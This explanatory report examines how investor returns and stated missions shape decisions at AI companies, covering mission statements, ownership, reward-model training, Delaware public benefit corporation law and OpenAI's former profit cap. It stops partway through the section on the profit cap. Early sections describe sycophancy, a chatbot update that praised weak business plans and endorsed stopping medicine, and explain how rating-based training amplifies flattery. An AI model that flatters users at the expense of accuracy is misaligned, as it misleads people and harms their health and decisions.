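# Profit obligations and the benefit of humanity in AI companies' value choices

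## The stated missions, the investors and how a commercial model is trained

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence say they exist to benefit humanity, but they also sell products and have taken money from investors who expect a return. The same decision can often serve both aims, but sometimes they conflict. Suppose a company tests a new version of its chatbot on a small share of its users, who give it more thumbs-up ratings than the old version and come back to it more often. The new version is also more likely to tell them that a weak business plan is brilliant, or that they can safely stop a medicine they dislike. The ratings are a reason to release it, even though users would be better off without it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update of roughly this kind to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

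What a company does at such a moment depends partly on what it has said it is for.

### The missions and their wording

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founding announcement, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, gave the aim as "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Its present mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and stated, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In company law, a fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. In the Charter's next sentence, OpenAI said it expected to need substantial resources, and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among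 employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. That April, chief executive Sam Altman had set out the company's current principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which restates the mission but does not mention a fiduciary duty to anyone.

OpenAI's tax returns give a more detailed record, because an American nonprofit must describe its mission in them every year. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the statements from 2016 to 2024. Every statement through 2023 described OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2018 OpenAI dropped a promise to share its plans and capabilities openly. In 2021 it changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to building it in-house, and in 2022 it added the word "safely". The 2024 return cut the statement to a single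 sentence giving the AGI mission, which removed both "safely" and the clause on financial return. Fortune (2026) counted six changes over the same nine returns, while Willison's comparison shows five.

The 2024 cut is easy to overinterpret. OpenAI had run a for-profit subsidiary since 2019, so the old clause had fit the business poorly for years, and deleting it brought the text into line with a change that had already happened. Fortune quotes OpenAI's explanation on safety, which is that it planned to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". On that account safety is a means to the mission, though the mission's wording no longer includes it.

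Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' financial interests. A second post by Willison (2026) quotes the charter documents that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 the stated benefit was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 has "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, keeps that wording and calls this aim the "Company Purpose". *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), an opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, counts 42 uses of the term in the filing's 318 pages and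 highlights Anthropic's warning to investors that it cannot assure them it will achieve the purpose.

OpenAI's mission thus describes an outcome for the world, while Anthropic's mainly describes a way of working, along with an outcome. Neither includes a way to measure success. A manager deciding on the flattering chatbot update can look up ratings and return visits within the hour, but cannot look up how much "benefit to all of humanity" the update would add or subtract. Ratings and return visits are proxies, measurable things that stand in for what one cares about, and much of the trouble with commercial AI comes from which proxies a company uses and who chose them.

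The other large developers have made weaker promises, or have made them in forms that bind the company less. Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* gives the laboratory's mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but the laboratory is part of Google. Google's own older mission, as Google DeepMind recounts it, is to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a conventional listed company. So is Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising and has no public benefit status. Elon Musk's xAI went the opposite way from OpenAI. It started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing CNBC. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. NDTV Profit's *SpaceX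 IPO Opens Tomorrow* quotes SpaceX's mission, which includes making life multiplanetary and "to understand the true nature of the universe". Musk kept 85.1 percent of the votes when SpaceX went public, according to The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*, so in practice he largely decides its purpose.

### Who owns the companies and who decides

A company raises money by selling shares. A shareholder owns part of the company and gains when it pays out profits or when the shares rise in value. Shareholders elect a board of directors instead of running the business themselves. The board picks and supervises the chief executive, and the executives hire everyone else.

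When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that can elect a majority of its board, it argued that all the key mechanisms of corporate accountability push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first, even if the law permits them to do otherwise. It noted that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that directors are often paid partly in shares. Anthropic had a reason to put the point strongly, since it was presenting the trust as the remedy, but shareholders do have powers over directors that other people lack. A dissatisfied customer can at least stop paying, while someone who is harmed by the product but never uses it has no vote, contract or payment to withhold. Economists call effects on people who are neither buyer nor seller externalities, whether good or bad, and Anthropic's case for an unusual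 structure rests on the claim that AI may create very large ones.

Votes need not follow money. Anthropic has shares with one vote each, and others, held mostly by strategic business partners, with none. A nonprofit parent is a more drastic way to separate the two. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay its earnings out to private people, but it can own part of a business and choose the people who govern it. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes such an arrangement. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. Yet it held only 26 percent of the shares after the recapitalization of October 2025, the change that replaced OpenAI's capped profit interests with ordinary shares in a PBC. Microsoft had roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47. (Fortune's statement that the nonprofit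 "ceded 74% control" fits the shares and does not fit the right to appoint the board.)

Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that this arrangement ties profit to purpose. The more the company succeeds, he reasoned, the more the Foundation's stake is worth and the more it can give away, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI's risks. His argument covers what happens to money after the company earns it, but not how the company earns it. If the flattering update brought in more subscribers, that too would raise the value of the Foundation's stake.

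In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to outside investors, and anyone can trade them afterwards. The company must first publish a prospectus that sets out its finances, governance and risks. Anthropic's IPO in autumn 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, before falling to about $95 that afternoon. Months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's duty to balance shareholders' interests against humanity's could lead some investors to discount the stock. There was no obvious discount on the first day, but one day's trading is not enough to determine what the same company would have been worth as an ordinary corporation.

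### How a company makes an assistant

Developing an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins with pretraining. Engineers tune a neural network, a program with billions or more of adjustable numbers, until it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of answering questions, so it is next trained on example conversations that show the kind of answers the company wants.

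Then come the ratings. In the standard recipe a rater sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The rater may be a paid contractor or another AI model that grades answers according to written instructions, and companies can add the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ordinary users. From many such judgments engineers fit a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The usual formula ties the scores to the raters' choices:

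P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that raters choose A about 73 percent of the time. The score is used as a reward signal, which means that training makes the model produce more of the answers that score highly. The formula does not include the raters' reasons for preferring A, so an answer can score highly because it is correct or because it praises them.

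In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for drifting too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, where training reaches the best trade-off between score and penalty, the odds of answer A over answer B are their starting value multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β), where r is the reward model's score.

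Training can turn a mild preference into something close to a fixed habit. Suppose a model has only two possible replies, one frank and one flattering, and begins by giving each half the time. Raters prefer the flattering reply in 73 percent of comparisons, a one-point lead. With β at 0.5, training raises the flattering reply from 50 percent of the time to about 88 percent. With β at 0.25, it rises to about 98 percent. Real training mixes many signals and stops short of the ideal, so these numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect. The habit in this example is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

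Developers now use many rewards that do not depend on anyone's taste, because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. These rewards help reduce flattery only when a question has a checkable answer, and most questions about a marriage or a business plan do not.

Developers also write down how they want the model to behave, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. Human raters and AI graders can work from such a document, and a company can use it to define flattery as a fault. How much that rule changes the model depends on its weight in the final score relative to everything else that raises the score. A company can also steer a finished model without further training by placing standing instructions, called the system prompt, before each conversation.

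Before a wide release, staff and outside testers try the candidate model, and the company may run an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares what they do. The comparison usually uses an engagement metric, a measure of how much people use a product, such as daily users, return rate or time spent. An A/B test need not be used to train the model, but it influences which of several trained models the public gets, so it can favour flattery even when the training signals did not.

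AI companies often release models in stages. Altman describes OpenAI's approach as iterative deployment, in which society encounters each new level of capability in turn. He commits the company to err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and to relax constraints as evidence comes in. The weakness of this approach is that ratings and usage data arrive within hours, while damage to a person's judgment or health may take months to show, and the company may never hear of it.

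### Where money enters

Investors and customers can influence the chatbot update at several points, and at most of these points their influence can make the model flatter users without anyone asking for that.

A board can back managers who hold back an update, or it can replace them. How far it may give up revenue for the users' sake depends on the company's legal form and on who elects the directors. Board-level arrangements may also have no effect on such a decision. Anthropic wrote of its trust that it does not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or in ordinary commercial strategy. A change in a chatbot's tone is a day-to-day decision, so the trust could work as Anthropic designed it without ever considering the update.

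Funders' requirements affect the model less directly. Investors and lenders expect growth, and a company that has promised it has less room to turn down an update that users return to, even if no investor has heard of the update. Training rewards have the most direct effect because they build raters' preferences into the model, so a model can learn to flatter users without any executive choosing that.

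A company's incentives also depend on what it sells. An advertising business earns from attention and a subscription business from renewals, while Anthropic earns mostly from use. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus describes a "pay-for-intelligence" model, in which customers pay according to how much they use its models, and that the company expects this to remain the substantial majority of its revenue. Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Billing by use can tempt a company to make answers longer than the client needs, because longer answers earn more. But a firm that pays a large bill for working code has the means and the motive to check what it got, while a person who asks a free chatbot whether to stop a medicine has much less of either.

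## What directors owe shareholders and what a public benefit corporation changes

If the directors of an ordinary company blocked the flattering chatbot update that managers wanted to release, knowing that revenue would suffer, shareholders who sued them would almost certainly lose. Courts do not require directors to choose the most profitable course in everyday business decisions, although many people believe the law does, and a few famous court opinions contain language that encourages the belief. Courts are more demanding in a handful of situations, such as the sale of the company, and the legal form of OpenAI and Anthropic makes a difference mainly in those situations.

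Both companies are Delaware corporations, as are more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Delaware's Court of Chancery specializes in company disputes and decides them without juries. Lawyers across the country follow its opinions on directors' duties.

### The duty in an ordinary corporation

Directors owe a fiduciary duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. When a shareholder challenges a decision, the court normally applies the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors were adequately informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholder produces facts that overturn this presumption, the court will uphold any decision with a rational business purpose, including decisions that lost money and that the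 judge would never have made. A board that blocks an update because it makes an AI model flatter users can explain that users will stop trusting a product that misleads them, and the court will not examine whether that prediction is correct.

Under this rule, courts enforce less than the law requires of directors. Travis Laster, a Court of Chancery judge, used the usual terms for this distinction in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024). The standard of conduct describes what directors should do, and the standard of review is the test a court applies when someone sues. Directors of an ordinary corporation should promote the company's value for its shareholders, but the standard of review is so lenient that they can give a good deal to employees, customers or charity if they can connect the gift to the company's value. Laster cites an older Delaware case in which the court upheld a charitable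 donation on that reasoning.

The best-known statement of the profit duty is the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends at Ford Motor Company, which had far more cash than it needed, and said he would put the money into expansion and cheaper cars. His stated ambition was "to employ still more men" and to spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop Ford's expansion, reasoning that judges are not business experts. Ford probably lost on the dividend because he talked as though his shareholders had earned enough already. The Dodges would have had a much weaker case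 if he had spoken only of selling more cars.

Delaware's closest equivalent is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster held most of the shares in craigslist, the classified advertising site, and ran it largely as a community service that charged for only a few kinds of listing. eBay owned about 28 percent and had started a competing site. To keep eBay from gaining control of craigslist, the two men adopted a rights plan that would have heavily diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. They defended the plan as protection for craigslist's public-spirited culture. The Court of Chancery struck it down. The judge reasoned that directors who choose a for-profit form must promote the company's value for its shareholders, and cannot justify a defensive measure by a policy that openly aims not to promote that value. He did not order craigslist to charge for more listings,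 however, so Newmark and Buckmaster could continue to pass up most of the money the company could have made.

The rule is stricter when a company sells control. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), Revlon's board had favoured a bidder who promised to protect the company's noteholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once a company is for sale, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders and may not accept less to help other groups. If two bidders offered cash for an AI company with an ordinary charter, and both were equally certain to pay, the board would have to take the higher bid even if that bidder planned to disband the safety team.

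Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes a similar point about Musk's takeover of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He argues that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his bid would have breached their duties, because the offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. This would be too strong as a general rule, since Delaware lets a board turn down a bid it honestly thinks too low, but Twitter's directors could not have given that reason after their advisers' valuation.

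Directors also owe this duty to the shareholders of one company at a time, as *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* settled. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most of the company's investors also own shares in many other companies, so harm that Facebook and Instagram do to the wider economy hurts those investors through their other holdings. He concluded that Meta's directors should manage the company with the whole economy in mind. Because Meta had asked for dismissal before trial, Laster had to accept the complaint's factual claims as true. McRitchie cited press reports that Meta's internal research had linked Instagram use to worse body image among teenage girls. He also alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, had refused changes to Facebook's algorithm that would have reduced both misinformation and engagement.

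Laster dismissed the case anyway. He held that directors serve shareholders as investors in that company, so a board does not breach its duty by choosing a profitable strategy that imposes costs on others. He said the law ordinarily handles externalities through regulation and taxes, and noted that founders who want directors to have a different duty can write one into the charter.

*Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors' Fiduciary Duties* (2024), by Orrick, the law firm that defended Meta, summarizes directors' duty as maximizing the corporation's long-term value. A board is therefore free to reduce harms when it thinks doing so will benefit the company. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) found the ruling unsurprising but objected that the opinion's broad phrasing could cast doubt on this freedom.

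Legal scholars still disagree about how far directors' duty to seek profit goes. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy*, cite Lynn Stout's article urging law schools to stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford*. They contrast it with the argument by Leo Strine, later Delaware's chief justice, that everyone should recognize that for-profit corporations will seek profit by all legal means. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, reports the widely held view that Delaware law lets directors protect other groups only when doing so is consistent with shareholders' long-term wealth. The business judgment rule protects directors on either view, so the disagreement affects what they can safely admit to more than what they can do.

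### The Delaware statute

Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010. Delaware created its public benefit corporation in 2013, and about 40 states now have a similar law. Delaware's rules take up eight short sections, 361 to 368, in the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of the Delaware Code.

A PBC's charter must identify one or more specific public benefits. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The statute's examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects. Anthropic's "long term benefit of humanity" qualifies, and so would a purpose as narrow as supporting amateur choirs in one town.

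Section 365(a), the central provision, requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. For the flattering update, a PBC board would have to balance the expected revenue with the interests of users who might act on bad advice and with the charter's stated benefit. The statute gives no weights or order of priority, and no minimum for any of the three. Balancing is mandatory, but a board that gives users' interests a small weight every time has arguably still met the requirement. OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for safety and security decisions, which excludes shareholders' finances from the balance.

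Section 365(b) then makes the duty very hard to enforce. When a decision involves the balance, a director satisfies the fiduciary duties owed to shareholders and the company if the decision is informed and disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This protection, known as a safe harbor, is about as generous as the business judgment rule. It covers directors who sacrifice profit for the mission as well as those who sacrifice the mission for profit.

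Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in such decisions, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. Founders and executives with fortunes in company stock can therefore count as disinterested when they weigh the stock price against the public interest. Delaware also lets companies write charters that free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A court could still order directors to act, but it could rarely make them pay damages.

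The public benefit form gives the public no claim of its own against directors, because it creates no duty to any person based on that person's interest in the public benefit or in the effects of the company's conduct. If a company's chatbot misleads a user about medicine, that user is among the materially affected people the board is supposed to consider, but the user cannot sue the directors for failing to do so. Other laws, including consumer protection and product liability, still apply as they would to an ordinary company. State attorneys general have had influence over OpenAI for a different reason, which is that it has a nonprofit parent.

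The statute provides a report instead of a right to sue, and only shareholders are entitled to it. At least every two years, a PBC must give them a statement of how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards and an assessment of success. Because the board picks both the objectives and the standards, it can largely avoid being assessed on anything it does not want measured. A charter or bylaw may require more frequent statements, publication or an outside certificate. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) points out that many other states require such measures by default, including outside evaluations and public annual reports. A listed company would struggle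 to keep a statement to all its shareholders confidential, so a publication requirement matters more at unlisted companies.

### Who may sue

Only shareholders can bring an action to enforce the balancing duty, and only if they own enough stock on the day they file. The usual threshold is 2 percent of the outstanding shares, which several plaintiffs may reach by adding their holdings together. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of shares. If V is the total market value of a listed company's shares, then:

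minimum holding = the smaller of 0.02 × V and $2 million

Two percent of a company's shares is worth $2 million when its market value is $100 million, so nearly every sizable listed company falls under the $2 million limit. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2 percent would be $30 billion, but the rule requires only $2 million, or about one share in every 750,000. At the $95 or so that Anthropic's shares traded for on their first afternoon, that is about 21,000 shares.

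Only the 2 percent rule applies to a private company. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, give valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $840 billion for OpenAI as of June 2026, when neither traded publicly. A plaintiff therefore needed shares worth $19.3 billion at Anthropic or $16.8 billion at OpenAI, which restricted such suits to a handful of the largest holders. Anthropic's listing in November cut its threshold by a factor of almost ten thousand. A small pension fund can now meet it, as can a group of employees who pool their shares.

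Easier access to the suit does not necessarily help the mission. The suit enforces a balance that includes shareholders' financial interests, so an investor can use it to argue that the board favored humanity too much. Plaintiffs must also meet the ordinary conditions for a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf and whose proceeds go to the company. One condition is that the plaintiff must generally have owned shares at the time of the disputed decision. Somebody who buys $2 million of stock in protest at last month's product release is normally too late to sue over that release.

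The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256* rewrote this section in 2020. The old text allowed qualifying shareholders to bring a derivative suit, without mentioning other kinds. The new text bars anyone below the threshold from bringing any action to enforce the balancing duty, "including any individual, derivative or any other type".

### Leaving the form

The same act made it easier to stop being a PBC. Until July 2020, a company needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to delete its public benefit from the charter or to merge into a company without the same commitment. The act repealed that rule, leaving the majority vote that Delaware requires for most charter changes. It also removed the two-thirds vote for becoming a PBC, which was the change many of the form's supporters cared about because the old requirement had discouraged conversions. The CLS Blue Sky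 Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020) describes the new requirement as a majority of the outstanding shares, both to become a PBC and to stop being one.

A charter can set a higher bar. Dammann compared the charters of all 19 PBCs that had ever been listed, leaving out those that went public by merging with a cash shell, with the charters of similar ordinary companies. Some PBC charters had several provisions that strengthened the commitment, such as obstacles to changing it or protection for the board against shareholder pressure. Others had none, and most fell in between. Companies whose law firms had more experience with the form tended to include more of these provisions. Dammann concludes that practice is still developing and that lawmakers should hold off on tightening the statute. But his findings can also be read as showing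 that the PBC label alone is weak evidence of how firmly a company has bound itself.

Fisch and Solomon, law professors at Pennsylvania and Berkeley, ask what value the statute provides once shareholders can abandon the form so easily, and whether its benefits can survive in a publicly traded company. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, is more favourable. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, he calls the PBC "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies whose goals go beyond shareholder gains. The form is clear, but since 2020 its durability has depended on the charter and on who holds the votes. Anthropic's founders evidently did not think the form sufficient. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, their outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describe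 PBC status as the first step, after which the company added the trust.

### The first ruling on the balancing duty

No court decision interpreted the Delaware statute in its first thirteen years. Dorff and colleagues named the lack of case law as one of the main reasons companies hesitated to adopt the form. The first decision came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026).

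The company was MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. According to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*, it ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its largest lenders gained control through a financing deal, and current and former shareholders sued. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that a special committee of directors had evaluated the deal and that the plaintiffs accepted the committee's independence. They complained that the committee had not properly tested the market for a better offer, and they also sued the lenders for allegedly helping the committee breach its duties.

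In an ordinary corporation, the complaint would have relied on the *Revlon* duty to get the best price, but the court held that PBC directors have no such duty. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that the judge distinguished what directors must do from how a court reviews what they did. PBC directors must balance price against other interests, so they cannot also be required to maximize it. *Revlon* might still influence how closely a court examines their decision. The judge raised the possibility of a modified test, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", and suggested, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), that the committee's process would have passed it. He did not have to settle the question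 because the section 365(b) safe harbor decided the case. The committee was informed and disinterested, and the plaintiffs had challenged only what shareholders received, not how the committee weighed the other interests. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs could not file it again.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) says that under the ruling, PBC directors "can and must balance" shareholders' money with the other interests. A court decision now supports their right to do so. An AI company's board that sold to a lower bidder because it trusted that bidder with the technology would have a far better defence as a PBC than under an ordinary charter. The directors' duty to balance these interests has been tested much less, because nobody in the case claimed that they had neglected the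 company's mission. This was the first Delaware decision on PBCs, so no Delaware court had by then ruled on such a claim.

Some doubt remains even about how well the law protects directors. The ruling came from the Court of Chancery, a trial court, and the Delaware Supreme Court may disagree. The complaint was also weak. Akerman, another law firm, notes the court's repeated remarks that the plaintiffs had not obtained the company's books and records, which shareholders can demand before suing. Minutes showing that directors had never discussed the mission could support an argument that their decision was uninformed and so outside the safe harbor. Akerman advises PBC boards to record the balancing expressly in the minutes. This will better protect a board in court, whether or not the discussion changed any director's mind.

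### Legal cover and its limits

Michael Dorff, the lead author of the 2021 study, now directs a business law institute at the University of California, Los Angeles. In HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, he says the form lets companies with sincere missions pursue them "without fear of being sued". In the same article, he compares it to a workout buddy waiting at the gym, who makes you more likely to get up at five in the morning but does not oblige you to. *A Strong First Step* (2026) holds that boards which are sincere about balancing will look at everything a decision gains or costs people, and not just at what it does to profit. That condition matters because the statute provides no way to distinguish these boards from those that treat balancing as a formality.

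Sceptics complain that the public benefit corporation form adds nothing, because ordinary companies already have all the latitude they need, and that it misleads by making ordinary profit-seeking look respectable. Dorff and colleagues cite several legal scholars who hold the first view. Jill Fisch, quoted by HeadTopics, sees the AI companies' use of the form partly as an effort to reassure the public and regulators, and doubts that it earns them that reassurance. She adds that what counts as socially responsible AI is "really contestable".

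The legal cover matters more for some decisions than for others. It adds little in the case of the flattering update, because the business judgment rule already protects a board that rejects the update, and nobody can force a board to reject it under either corporate form. The cover is valuable in a sale of control. It also helps when directors want to announce in advance that they will accept a lasting loss for the public's sake, for instance by promising to withhold a profitable model they consider dangerous. Directors of an ordinary corporation who made that promise without explaining how shareholders would eventually gain would be close to the position in which craigslist's directors lost. A PBC board could openly give the public benefit as its reason. PBC status may also affect smaller decisions, because executives can argue for a concession inside the company without having to present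 it as good business. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

### What companies have done with the form

Research on PBCs has mostly asked whether investors will fund them. Dorff and colleagues collected every Delaware PBC that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019 and found 295, which had raised more than $2.5 billion in total. The money came largely from ordinary venture capital firms, which have a duty to maximize profit for their own investors. Funding rounds were slightly smaller than at comparable companies, and PBCs that sold to consumers received more on average than other PBCs. The higher funding for consumer companies is consistent with the label serving as marketing, since shoppers are more likely than business clients to notice it, but Dorff and colleagues also considered other explanations. They expected the form to remain mostly with small, young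 companies in the medium term, though five years later the two best-known PBCs had a combined valuation of more than $1.8 trillion.

Chen and Mezzanotti had the larger dataset, covering all 5,588 PBCs registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, about 1 percent of the corporations formed there since 2013. Within three years of founding, 11.2 percent of PBC start-ups had raised venture capital, against 5.6 percent of others. The gap was 2.9 percentage points, still about half the typical rate, after controlling for founding year, industry and location and excluding companies that converted later. Of the companies that converted to PBCs and raised venture capital, nearly 80 percent converted after the first investment. Venture investors usually hold a veto over such changes, so they can hardly have seen the form as a serious threat to their returns.

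Chen and Mezzanotti attribute the pattern to matching between founders with social aims and investors who share them. Funds with stated social objectives were more likely to back PBCs, and investment in PBCs fell in states that stopped public pension funds from considering such aims. Investors may also accept the form readily because they give up little by doing so, which would fit part of the evidence. Chen and Mezzanotti write that nothing guarantees that a PBC will "be operated differently" from a standard corporation. Their study tracks funding and whether companies were later sold or listed, and no comparable study has established whether PBC boards make different choices about products.

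Listed PBCs are the closest precedents for Anthropic, and fewer than two dozen exist. They include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva Systems, which converted in 2021, eight years after its listing. All are far smaller than Anthropic. Dana Brakman Reiser, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, expects the danger to come from a falling share price. She told HeadTopics that this would put huge pressure on a company to give up PBC status, whatever its governance.

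Allbirds, the shoe company, fits her description. It became a PBC while still private, to advance an environmental mission, and went public in 2021. After a long fall in its share price, it switched this year from footwear to AI computing infrastructure and dropped its PBC status. It told regulators that it would now serve its stockholders' best interests "without balancing" them against environmental conservation. The case is imperfect evidence about market pressure, because a company changing industries might have changed its stated purpose anyway.

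xAI left without ever having listed. Its Nevada form asked more of it than Delaware asks of OpenAI or Anthropic. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada required a yearly assessment by an outsider and a published report on the company's public impact. When xAI gave up the status in May 2024, Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI, as MediaPost notes. Reporters learned of the change from state filings the following year. In May 2025 Altman was still naming xAI, along with Anthropic, as an example when he told OpenAI's staff that PBCs had become the standard structure for laboratories like theirs.

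## How OpenAI's cap on investor profit worked and what replaced it

Delaware's public benefit form lets directors weigh investors' returns against other interests but does not cap those returns. From 2019 until October 2025, OpenAI was a capped-profit company, in which investors' returns stopped at a fixed multiple of their investment and the rest went to the nonprofit.

### The 2019 structure

In early 2019 OpenAI had around 100 staff and had concluded that the most impressive AI systems needed far more computing power than it could afford. It expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and salaries, more than a charity could raise from donors. That March, OpenAI (2019) said that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission, so it had set up a new company, OpenAI LP. LP stands for limited partnership, a business in which a general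 partner makes the decisions while limited partners contribute money or work and share in the payouts. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who sat on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft followed in July 2019 with $1 billion. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps.

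First-round backers could receive up to 100 times what they put in, a multiple that OpenAI called commensurate with the risks. In general, a capped investor receives:

payout = the smaller of s × V and m × I

Here V is the total the company pays out, s is the investor's share of it, m is the cap multiple and I is the sum invested. Suppose a first-round investor put in $10 million for a 1 percent share. Its limit is $1 billion, which it reaches when the company has paid out $100 billion. If the company pays out $500 billion in total, an ordinary 1 percent shareholder would collect $5 billion, but the capped investor keeps $1 billion and the other $4 billion goes to the nonprofit.

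TechCrunch used the same $10 million investment to show how high the limit was, and reported worries that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI start-ups. This was a fair objection in 2019, because very few start-up investments return a hundredfold, but OpenAI's growth later weakened it. If the company was worth $3 billion when the first backers invested, their stakes would have reached the limit on paper at a valuation of $300 billion, ignoring dilution from later share sales. By January 2025 OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $340 billion.

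OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples in later rounds. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that no formula tied these later caps to the company's valuation, and cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was "single digits now". In 2023, however, the press reported a new rule under which the cap would rise over time. If a cap of 100 rose by a fifth each year, it would pass 600 within ten years, and an investor whose stake grew more slowly would never reach it.

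### Shares, a warrant and a spending commitment

The recapitalization turned all these claims into ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Taylor valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent at about $130 billion, and Fortune put Microsoft's 27 percent at around $135 billion. Both figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

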